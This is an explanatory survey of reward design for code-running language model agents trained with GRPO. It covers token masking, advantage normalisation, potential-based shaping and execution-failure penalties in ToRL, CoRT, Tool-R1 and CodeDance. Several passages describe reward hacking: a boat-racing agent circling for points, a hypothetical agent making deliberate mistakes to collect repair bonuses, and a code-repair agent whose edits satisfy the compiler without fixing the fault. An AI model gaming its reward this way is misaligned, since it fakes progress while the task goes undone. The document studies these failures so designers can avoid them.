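# Reward design for language model agents that run code: choosing tools and recovering from failed runs

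## How an agent that runs code is trained with rewards

A code-executing agent is a language model that acts by writing code, has it run, and reads the output before its next step. People use such agents to solve mathematics problems, query databases and repair software. Reinforcement learning is one way to train them. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Reward design means choosing the scoring rule. The simplest rule rewards only a correct final result. Other rules also reward code that runs, the right choice of tool, code that matches the agent's stated plan, or repair after a failure. Any of these additions can change what the agent learns in ways the designer did not intend.

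### One task through the loop

Suppose the task is to find the sum of the digits of 2^100. The agent first writes a plan in ordinary words to compute the power, split it into digits, and add them up. It then writes a line of Python, `print(sum(str(2**100)))`, and the surrounding software runs it. The run fails with a `TypeError` because the digits are still text characters and Python cannot add text to a number. The agent reads the error message, converts each character with `int()`, and submits `print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**100)))`. The output is 115, which the agent gives as its answer.

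A tool call is a request to run code or use an outside function. A turn is the model's output between two tool results, and the trajectory is the full record of the attempt, made up of reasoning, code, outputs and final answer. An execution failure occurs when the software cannot parse a tool call, the tool rejects it, or the call raises an error or times out. Recovery means completing the task after such a failure by repairing the call, switching tools or changing the plan.

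Earlier agents mostly called tools by writing text or JSON (a format for structured data) in a fixed layout. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed having agents act by writing Python instead, an approach called CodeAct. A single Python action can store a result in a variable, pass it to another tool, and loop over a long list of inputs, whereas a JSON agent needs one action per input. Python also produces error messages automatically, so nobody has to write feedback for each tool by hand.

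The team compared the formats on 17 models, using 82 hand-written tasks that typically need several tools. The best model they tried, gpt-4-1106-preview, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns with code. Code was best or tied for best on 12 of the 17 models. That count is less convincing than the results for the stronger models, because six of the eight open models solved at most four of the 82 tasks in any format. All of these models are long out of date, but later work on training agents kept the code format.

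Wang and colleagues trained their own agent by imitation, using about 7,000 recorded interactions. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, that this kind of imitation reproduces fixed patterns and leaves an agent poorly prepared for errors that were not in its examples. With reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own errors and learns which responses to them lead to a solved task.

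Training involves running a great deal of broken code, so it takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad program cannot damage anything outside. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for mathematics problems. The software stops the model as soon as it finishes a block of code, runs the block, and appends the real output after the words "Code Execution Result:". Without the forced stop, the model could keep writing and make up the output. The model could run code up to five times per attempt at first and up to ten times later in training.

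### Which tokens the training touches

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xue and colleagues write a trajectory as

$$o = (q, l_0, f_0, l_1, f_1, \dots, l_{K-1}, f_{K-1})$$

where $q$ is the task, $l_k$ is the model's output in turn $k$, and $f_k$ is the feedback from the tool. The model generated the $l$ parts. The interpreter generated the $f$ parts, and the training loss leaves them out. (The loss is the quantity that training drives down by adjusting the model's weights.)

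Each token has a mask value of 1 or 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, gives a 1 to reasoning, tool calls and the final answer, and a 0 to tool results and retrieved passages. In the digit-sum task, the text of the `TypeError` and the 115 that Python printed both get a 0, while the 115 that the agent then wrote as its answer gets a 1.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, gives two reasons for the mask. Without it, the model would learn to predict the rows that a database returned, which rewards memorising the data. The update would also include tokens the model never chose. The masked tokens stay in the model's context, so the agent still reads the error message when it writes the repair, but the message's own tokens are left out of the update.

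Studies disagree about how much harm leaving the mask off does. *Tool-Star* (2025) removed it while training a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools, and the reward quickly collapsed to −1. Earlier work with a single tool had found otherwise, and the *Tool-Star* team suspects that output from several tools makes training less stable. Tool output can cause problems even with the mask. Xue and colleagues found that interpreter text can be so unlike what the model saw in its original training that the model's own later turns become erratic, even though the interpreter text is excluded from the loss.

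### From rewards to advantages

A reward is one number for a whole attempt, and the algorithm has to turn it into an instruction for each token. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. For each task it samples a group of $G$ trajectories from the current model and scores each against the others:

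$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards, and $\text{std}(R)$ is their standard deviation. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ determines how strongly training makes that trajectory's tokens more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative).

Take four attempts at the digit-sum task, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise:

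- **Clean success:** the agent writes correct code at once and answers 115.
- **Repaired success:** the agent hits the `TypeError`, fixes the line and answers 115.
- **Clean miss:** the agent runs `print(len(str(2**100)))`, which counts the digits when it should add them. The code runs perfectly, and the agent answers 31.
- **Abandoned attempt:** the agent hits the `TypeError`, runs nothing more, and answers 112.

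The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If only one of the four had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a success gets more weight when it is rare. If all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, while some variants divide by 1, which would give advantages of ±0.5 for the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0.

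Training then adjusts the model to increase, averaged over all tokens with a mask of 1,

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability the updated model gives to token $t$ divided by the probability the old model gave it. The clipping limits each update. Once a good token has become more likely by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, a further increase brings no gain.

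The advantage in this expression is indexed only by trajectory. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes GRPO as broadcasting one advantage to every token the model wrote. In the repaired success, the broken line of code therefore gets the same +1 as the line that fixed it, and in the abandoned attempt, a sensible plan gets the same −1 as the made-up answer. Some of these errors average out over many groups, because broken lines appear in failed attempts more often than sound ones do, but the signal is noisy and gets noisier as trajectories grow longer.

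Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps deserve praise or blame. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), a study of GRPO in classical reinforcement learning environments, observes that the group comparison does not assign credit within an attempt. Xue and colleagues describe how, in agents that use tools, a mistake in a late turn brings the same penalty on the correct early turns, and the model drifts towards answering in a single turn. Some methods address this by giving tool tokens a different share of the credit. Zhang and colleagues still considered the problem largely unsolved in 2025.

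### Where a reward can enter

The rewards of 1 and 0 above are outcome rewards, computed from the final result alone. A process reward pays for intermediate steps, and either a fixed rule or a judging model can supply it. Reward shaping is the practice of adding such terms to the main reward to guide learning, usually as a weighted sum:

$$R = R_{\text{result}} + w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

For a code-executing agent there are seven obvious places to attach a term.

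| Where the reward enters | What it checks | In the digit-sum task |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Correct answer, or code that passes its tests | The answer is 115 |
| Format | Tool calls and answer follow the required layout | The code sits in a proper code block |
| Execution | The code ran without error | The `TypeError` counts against the agent |
| Tool choice | The right tool with the right arguments | Python, not a web search |
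| Plan–code consistency | The code does what the plan says | The code adds the digits and does not merely count them |
| Repair | The agent fixed a call that had failed | The agent added `int()` |
| Cost | Number of calls, tokens or seconds | One run or two |

The clean miss passes on format, execution, tool choice and resource use, but its answer is wrong. To avoid rewarding such runs, a designer can gate a term, so that it counts toward the reward only if another condition holds, usually a correct result.

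The interpreter reports whether code ran, but judging whether code matches a plan written in English requires interpretation, and designers often use another language model for this. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists known weaknesses of these judges, including a bias towards longer answers and sensitivity to the order of the options.

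The outcome reward already measures what the designer wants, and designers add other terms mainly because it is sparse. An agent that almost never solves a task almost never gets a signal from the outcome reward, but a term for partial progress can provide one from failed attempts. Adding terms also leaves more room for reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the designer wanted. According to Yang and colleagues, every shaping term gives the model another way to exploit the reward, so sparse rewards are harder to exploit.

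OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a faulty reward. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

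A formal result suggests that designers can't get rid of the problem in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the expected score on one can never lower it on the other. Across the set of all stochastic policies, which are rules for choosing actions that may involve chance, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the functions is constant and therefore useless for training. Non-trivial unhackable pairs can exist for smaller sets of policies. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee, but a particular reward may still be safe for the policies that training actually reaches.

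### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

One family of shaping terms does come with a guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked with Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Such a process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each move, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The theorem concerns shaping terms of the form

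$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the potential $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number. If the added reward has this form, every policy that is optimal with the extra term is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The form is also necessary: for any other kind of added reward, some process exists in which it leads to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the process.

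The proof uses $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that shaping changes this quantity to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ depends only on the state, the ranking of the available actions stays the same.

When $\gamma = 1$, as in nearly all training of language models, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no further reward. A limit on turns or tokens ensures this.

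The potential at the end matters too. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping terms over an attempt of $N$ steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\text{shaped total} = \text{original total} + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is harmless because the agent's actions can't change it, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on what the agent did. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and one worth 100 with a potential of 10. For any $\gamma$ above 10/99, the shaped reward is higher for the ending worth 0. Setting $\Phi$ to zero wherever an attempt stops, even if it stops only because it ran out of steps, fixes this problem.

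The same method can be applied to errors by setting $\Phi$ to −0.5 whenever the agent's latest run has failed and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 1$. When the `TypeError` appears, the potential drops from 0 to −0.5 and the agent receives −0.5. When the repaired code runs, the potential returns to 0 and the agent receives +0.5, so the total is zero. The total is also zero if the agent stops without repairing the code, because the potential returns to 0 when the attempt ends.

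A flat penalty of 0.5 for a failed run is not cancelled when the agent repairs its code, so the agent still loses 0.5. This can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose that writing code leads to the right answer 90% of the time but the first run fails 60% of the time, while answering without code is right 70% of the time. If the agent receives 1 for a right answer and nothing else counts, writing code earns 0.9 on average and answering without it earns 0.7. The flat penalty lowers the average for code by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, to 0.6, so the agent does better by not running code.

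A bonus of 0.5 for each repair has the opposite problem, because it rewards deliberate mistakes. An agent that writes correct code at once earns 1, one that makes a mistake on purpose and fixes it earns 1.5, and one that does so ten times earns 6. Researchers encountered this pattern before the theorem existed. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. DeepMind (2020) also attributes the CoastRunners boat's behaviour to shaping rewards that were not potential-based.

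### What the theorem means for GRPO

GRPO in its usual form adds up everything an attempt earned and uses the one total. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, the shaped total of trajectory $i$ is

$$R_i + \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}}) = R_i - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

All the trajectories in a group begin from the same task, so the potential-based term adds the same constant to each. The advantage formula subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant. The table gives the advantages for the four attempts at the digit-sum task under each scheme.

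| Attempt | Result only | Flat penalty of 0.5 for failed code | Bonus of 0.5 for a repair | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +1.34 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Repaired success | +1.00 | +0.45 | +1.35 | +1.00 |
| Clean miss | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Abandoned attempt | −1.00 | −1.34 | −0.96 | −1.00 |

Under the flat penalty, the repaired success is reinforced a third as strongly as the clean one, and the attempt whose code runs without errors but computes the wrong thing is only slightly discouraged. Under the repair bonus, the repaired success is reinforced more than twice as strongly as the clean one. The potential-based term has no effect.

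This result limits the theorem's use here. Potential-based shaping is useful in algorithms that learn step by step because it delivers the signal as soon as the error occurs. GRPO with one reward per trajectory loses that early timing. The result also means that any term that does change the advantages lacks the theorem's guarantee. Such a term may still help, since the theorem proves only that it misleads on some task, but experiments are needed to show that it does help.

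*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its own bonuses carry no guarantee. It says that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which trajectories score best, and that a bonus at every step is worse because it can favour longer attempts. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does invoke the theorem, for a shaping term used with GRPO. Its potential is zero at the question, and the shaping terms sum to the score of the finished response. Because that score differs between responses, it can change advantages and, by Grześ's argument, also which response is best.

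Another problem is that dividing by the standard deviation can give a small penalty the same effect as a large one. Suppose all four attempts at a hard task fail, two of them after an execution failure, and the designer has cautiously set the penalty for failed code at 0.01. The rewards are 0, 0, −0.01 and −0.01. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two attempts had solved the task and two had not. Making the penalty smaller doesn't change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.005.

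Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, showed what this can do over a whole training run. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and received a small extra reward whenever their predictions of the next observation became more accurate. The extra terms had the form of a difference in potentials, multiplied by 0.1, so over a whole attempt they could add or subtract at most 0.1, against 10 for success. (The theorem did not strictly apply, because the potential scored the agent's own predictions and so depended on the policy.)

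The training software, however, computed the mean and standard deviation over every step in the group, up to about 200 of them, rather than over the four totals, so the cancellation across an attempt gave no protection. In groups where every attempt had failed, small fluctuations in the prediction reward supplied most of the variation, and dividing by the standard deviation amplified them to full strength. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no chores. Cutting the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.03 and then to 0.01 did not help, and all three runs ended with success rates between 0 and 1 percent. When Wang kept the prediction reward and removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

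## ToRL and the penalty for code that fails to run

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems using Python. In one experiment, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any attempt whose code failed to run, the same flat penalty as in the digit-sum example, but accuracy did not improve. Other teams have since reported gains from rewards that depend on whether code runs, though their rules and training setups differ from ToRL's.

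### How ToRL worked

ToRL stands for Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning. Li and colleagues started from the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open mathematics models from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. These versions had received no instruction tuning and no worked examples of tool use. From 75,149 competition problems with answers that a program could check, they selected 28,740 for quality and a balanced range of difficulty. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and GRPO compared the attempts. When a run failed, the model received only the last line of the error message, such as `NameError: name 'a' is not defined`.

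The full reward had two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{code}}$$

Here $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{code}}$ is −0.5 if the attempt contains code that does not run and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues added $R_{\text{code}}$ because attempts with working code were more often correct, but their main experiments used only $R_{\text{answer}}$.

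ToRL's 7B model solved 43.3% of AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The same kind of training without a tool scored 14 points lower. Alibaba's instruction-tuned 7B model solved 26.7% with Python available. Across five benchmarks, ToRL's 1.5B model averaged 48.5% and its instruction-tuned counterpart averaged 41.3%. The paper reports an average of 62.1% for ToRL's 7B model, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%. The instruction-tuned 7B model averaged 47.4%.

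Li and colleagues took one answer per problem, so each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues retested the 7B model with 16 sampled answers per problem and measured 37.9% on AIME24.

Over the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and the share of code that ran without error also rose, even though the reward had no term for code. Broken code usually leaves the model without the number it needs, so rewarding correct answers already favours code that works. The penalty could only reinforce what the model was already learning.

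### The penalty run and a guess about it

Li and colleagues tested the penalty only on the 1.5B model, where it did not improve accuracy. They suggest that penalising errors may lead the model to write overly simple code, which rarely fails but can't solve hard problems. This is a guess, since they did not measure how simple the code was in the penalty run or whether the model wrote less code.

Such a pressure could come from the way GRPO computes advantages. Under ToRL's full reward, the four digit-sum attempts (a clean success, a success after a failed run, a clean miss and an abandoned attempt) would earn 1, 0.5, −1 and −1.5, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.03. The table gives the advantages for this mixed group and for two other groups of four, one with every answer wrong and one with every answer right. In each of those two groups, two attempts contain a failed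 run.

| Group of four | Right, all code ran | Right, a run failed | Wrong, all code ran | Wrong, a run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, no penalty | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mixed, with penalty | +1.21 | +0.73 | −0.73 | −1.21 |
| All wrong, with penalty | – | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| All right, with penalty | +1.00 | −1.00 | – | – |

The penalty does limited damage in the mixed group. A right answer reached after a failed run still gets +0.73, and simple code that runs but gives a wrong answer still gets −0.73. Right and wrong answers are 2 points apart in ToRL, so even with the penalty, running code raises the average reward if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than a quarter of the failure rate. With a failure rate of 60%, that threshold is 15 percentage points.

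The penalty lets the model learn from the all-wrong group, which would otherwise teach it nothing. The rewards in this group are −1, −1, −1.5 and −1.5, so the two wrong answers without a failed run get an advantage of +1. An attempt can get that +1 with trivial code that runs, or with no code at all.

Such groups come mostly from hard problems. About 44% of groups of 16 contain no right answer when the model solves the problem one time in 20, compared with only about 3% when it solves the problem one time in five. The penalty therefore encourages caution most on the problems where the model most needs to try something ambitious. That makes the guess plausible, though it would equally explain a model simply writing less code.

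*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* offers some support for this. In that paper, a code-repair agent was rewarded only for code that compiled. Its compile rate jumped early and then declined, while the share of repairs that both compiled and behaved correctly stagnated or fell slightly. The paper attributes this to syntactic shortcuts, edits that satisfy the compiler without fixing the fault. Unlike ToRL's reward, however, this one had no term for a correct result, so it encouraged shortcuts much more strongly.

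### One run leaves no room for repair

Running code slows training, so Li and colleagues capped the number of code runs per attempt, by default at one. After that, the software ignored further code and the model had to continue in words. The paper gives no cap for the penalty variant, but the default very probably applied, because the paper labels another variant by its cap of two and this one only by its penalty.

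With a cap of one run, an agent can't recover by fixing its code. If that run fails, the agent has already lost the 0.5 and can at best work out the answer in words. In the digit-sum task, it would read the `TypeError` and have to add up the digits of 2^100 unaided. The penalty can train the model to write code that works the first time or to write none, but not to repair code that fails. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads the error message, corrects an indexing error and runs the code again, which takes two runs.

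Raising the cap to two, without the penalty, increased average accuracy by about 2 points and lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds. Li and colleagues did not report results with both the penalty and a cap of two.

### Failed code in correct answers

The argument for the penalty depends on working code being correlated with right answers. Bai and colleagues measured how weak that correlation is in a similar model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 or −1 for the answer and nothing for code execution, and raised the cap on code runs from two to four during training. They then examined 960 responses to 60 AIME problems.

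Some code failed in 39.4% of the 345 correct responses and 64.0% of the 615 wrong ones. ToRL's rule would have deducted 0.5 from about 136 correct responses and nothing from the roughly 221 wrong ones (36.0%) whose code all ran. The rule would still have penalized wrong responses more often than correct ones, so it carries some information about correctness, but not much.

Bai and colleagues argue that error messages help because they prompt the model to revise its work, whereas the model tends to accept code with faulty logic unchecked if the code runs. Their figures only weakly support the claim that error messages lead to repairs. In about 5% of correct responses, an earlier run failed and the last one worked. In another 34.5%, the last run failed but the model still got the right answer, and the error message may or may not have helped.

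Their training curves also give reason to doubt that working code is a good training target. The share of code that ran rose for about 100 steps and then declined steadily, more sharply with a higher cap, while the answer reward kept rising. ToRL's penalty would have pushed against that decline even though the model was getting better at the task.

### CoRT: a penalty only when every run fails

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRT*, wanted to stop a model from getting stuck in an endless loop of failing code. (CoRT is short for Code-integrated Reasoning within Thinking.) Their reward is

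$$R = R_a + \omega R_c$$

where $R_a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_c$ is −1 if every run in the response failed and 0 otherwise. A single successful run cancels the penalty, so an agent that repairs its code loses nothing.

This rule applies far less often than ToRL's. Suppose 78% of code blocks run without error, roughly the rate of one of the CoRT models, and a response contains three blocks. If failures were independent, 53% of such responses would have at least one failed run, but only 1% would have three. Real failures cluster, so the actual difference is smaller, but it is still large.

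*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, tested the penalty on two 1.5B models. Both had already learned from examples to mix code with reasoning and could run code up to 15 times per response. With $\omega = 0.1$, one model peaked at 43.1% on AIME24, compared with 37.9% without the penalty. The other reached 41.0%, compared with 38.3%. Both models used code more as training went on, so the penalty did not lead them to avoid Python.

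Noise may account for part of these gains. Each score averages 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and sampling alone can move it by up to about 2 points. Comparing the peaks of two fluctuating curves adds more noise. The 5-point gain is less likely to be noise than the 3-point one.

A run with a penalty of 0.5 was more erratic, spiking to 41.4% at step 60 and then falling sharply. The team concludes that a strong penalty discourages the model from experimenting with code, but that run also started from a different fine-tuned model, so the penalty was not the only difference.

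The size of the penalty could matter because it changes the advantages. Suppose a group of four has two right and two wrong answers, and one of each is penalised. If the rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 apart, a penalty of 0.1 gives the penalised right answer an advantage of +0.90 and the other right answer +1.09. A penalty of 0.5 gives them +0.45 and +1.34. ToRL's advantages of +0.73 and +1.21 lie in between, because its penalty of 0.5 is only a quarter of the distance between its rewards for right and wrong answers.

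When every attempt in a group is wrong, the size of the penalty makes no difference because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so only which attempts are penalised matters. CoRT used 1,000 hard training problems that the model had solved in one of eight tries. With eight attempts per group, about a third of groups at the start of training would have contained no right answer. In those groups, the penalty favours a wrong attempt in which at least one run worked over one in which none did, but it doesn't punish errors along the way if some other run works.

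### Tool-R1: paying for the share of code that works

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-R1*, trained agents for tasks that involve web searches, documents and images. Their reward adds two fractions to the score for the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,\frac{N_{\text{parsed}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + 0.3\,\frac{N_{\text{executed}}}{N_{\text{parsed}}}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of code blocks the agent wrote, $N_{\text{parsed}}$ is the number that were valid Python, and $N_{\text{executed}}$ is the number that ran without error. A small language model scores the answer as 1, 0.5 or 0.

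Because the terms are shares of the agent's code blocks, the penalty for a failure shrinks as the agent writes more working code. An agent whose only block is valid Python but fails when run loses 0.3. If it then writes a version that works, the loss falls to 0.15. Under ToRL's rule, it would lose 0.5 in both cases. An agent could exploit the shares by adding trivial blocks that always run. It can't avoid the penalty by writing no code, because it submits even its final answer through a Python call.

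Adding the two terms raised the 7B model's accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for assistants, from 16.36% to 18.79%, or from 27 to 31 of the 165 validation questions. Selecting the training questions had alone produced a larger gain, from 9.09% to 16.36%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues kept only questions that an initial model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. This also removed most of the groups in which every answer was wrong, where the advantages would have depended only on a term for clean code.

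A similar term has worked on mathematics problems. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tried adding the share of valid tool calls to the reward, and this beat training on the outcome alone in all six of their settings. Their main method is different and normalises execution and task success separately.

### CodeDance: charging the turn that failed

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CodeDance*, trained a 7B model that answers questions about images by writing code to crop, mark and measure them. They give each turn $m$ a penalty $r_m$ of −0.5 if its code fails and 0 otherwise, and pass a fifth of any later penalty back to the turn before:

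$$R_m = r_m + 0.2\,R_{m+1}$$

If the agent writes code that fails, repairs it and then answers, its three turns get −0.5, 0 and 0. The algorithm then subtracts the average over the whole training batch, which is negative whenever some code in the batch has failed, so the failed turn ends up below average and the repair slightly above average. In ToRL, by contrast, the broken code and everything the agent wrote after it shared one reduced advantage.

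CodeDance also rewards the share of code runs in a response that succeed, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many attempts in the group had the right answer. The factor is about 0.68 when all were wrong and −0.08 when all were right, so working code raises the reward most on hard questions and slightly lowers it on easy ones. An attempt with a wrong answer gets half the amount.

Song and colleagues compared several rewards on seven benchmarks. Rewarding the answer and its format gave an average accuracy of 66.8%. A bonus for successful runs in correct responses lowered accuracy to 65.6% and raised the average number of turns from 1.42 to 2.26, because the model used tools on questions that did not need them. The reward that adapts to difficulty gave 67.5%, and adding the penalty for failed turns gave 68.1%. The penalty raised accuracy on five benchmarks and lowered it on two.

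The more recent *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also penalises failed turns. It trains agents to repair software, and a tool error lowers the advantage of that turn's tokens by at most 0.25 before standardisation.

### Why the results conflict

| Design | What costs reward | Runs or turns allowed in training | Score without the term | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
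| ToRL | Any failed run: 0.5 | 1 by default | – | No improvement |
| CoRT | Every run failing: 0.1 | 15 | 37.9% and 38.3% | 43.1% and 41.0% |
| Tool-R1 | The share of code that fails: up to 0.6 | 10 | 16.36% | 18.79% |
| CodeDance | Each failed turn: 0.5 | 6 | 67.5% | 68.1% |

ToRL's penalty most likely brought no gain because of how many times the agent could run code. Every design that reported a gain let the agent try again after a failure and gave it a better reward for a repair. A repair cancels the penalty in CoRT, raises the share of successful runs in Tool-R1, and avoids the penalty in CodeDance. ToRL's experiment with the penalty probably allowed no second try, and its rule would not have rewarded a repair anyway.

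The starting models also differed. The CoRT and CodeDance models had learned to write code from examples before reinforcement learning. ToRL's base model used code in only 40% of its responses at first, so a penalty could make it use code even less. Tool-R1 did not include earlier training on examples, but its agents had to act through code.

No team has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, and some of the disagreement may be noise. Tool-R1's gain is four questions, and CodeDance's turn penalty adds 0.6 points. Both gains are small enough that repeating the training could erase them. ToRL's negative result comes from one small model.

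## Scoring execution success apart from task success

Most of these designs add an execution term to the task reward, and GRPO then normalises the sum. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang and colleagues normalise the two scores separately before combining them. They also discourage failed calls for a different reason, which is that a failed call and its error message stay in the agent's context and the agent rereads them before every later step. They measured whether this leftover text makes later steps worse, then trained agents to produce less of it.

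### Error Token Density

Error Token Density (ETD) is the share of an agent's history that failed actions and their error messages take up:

$$\text{ETD}(\tau) = \frac{|\tau_{\text{err}}|}{|\tau|}$$

Here $|\tau|$ is the number of tokens in the history and $|\tau_{\text{err}}|$ is the number of those tokens in failed actions and the errors they produced. If the digit-sum agent's history is 200 tokens long and the broken line and its `TypeError` take up 30 of them, the density is 15%. One long error message can raise the density more than several short ones.

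Wang and colleagues first had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with at most 20 turns per game. Actions in ALFWorld are short commands, not code, and a failure is a command that the game rejects. The model completed 40.1% of games when the failure density was zero, between 11.7% and 16.7% when it was above zero but below 40%, and 6.7% when it was 40% or more. Stronger models show a similar gap. GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of its error-free games and 33.3% of its games with errors.

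These figures show only an association. Hard games lead to more errors and fewer completions, whatever text is in the context. Success also ends the game, so an agent that finishes early has fewer turns to make mistakes.

### What the failure text does by itself

To isolate the effect of the text, Wang and colleagues stopped unfinished games a quarter or half of the way through. They then continued each game several times from the same state, with the same number of moves left. One continuation kept the original history. Others added one, two or three turns of invalid commands and error messages, or the same number of neutral turns with the same token count. None of the added turns changed the state of the game.

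The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, first for insertions a quarter of the way through and then for insertions halfway.

| Turns inserted | Failure text | Neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | −3.8 / −2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | −1.9 / −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | −2.6 / −2.9 |

Failure text lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of the same length. This extra drop does not clearly grow with the number of failures. Three failures lower performance more than one does mainly because they make the history longer. Three repetitions of the quarter-way test gave nearly the same figures, but they reused the same games, so other games could still give different results.

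The extra loss is also much smaller than the 33-point gap in the natural games. Most of that gap probably comes from hard games and agents that were already stuck, although a stuck agent can have many more failures than the three inserted here.

Wang and colleagues also tried deleting failures. Removing the latest one from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. This is weaker evidence than the insertions, because no comparison removed an equal amount of neutral text, so a shorter history may account for part of the gain. The two results also come from different sets of histories, since the second deletion requires at least two failures. Agents in those histories may have been repeating a rejected command, and deleting the repeats could have broken the loop.

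### How the error reaches the agent

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) offers one explanation for such loops. The experiments measured how likely six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to write a failing call before the attempt and again after the call and its error were in the context. Among four candidate actions, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

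Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the text of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect. Models tend to copy what is in their context, and the error message was too weak to counteract this. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt and trying again led to the most repetition. It made exact repeats 2.6 times as common and did not change task success. Deletion restores the context that produced the failed call, so a model that always picks the most likely next token writes the same call again. Deletion may have worked better in ALFWorld because the latest failures there were not always the latest turns, so the remaining history could differ from the one that led to the error.

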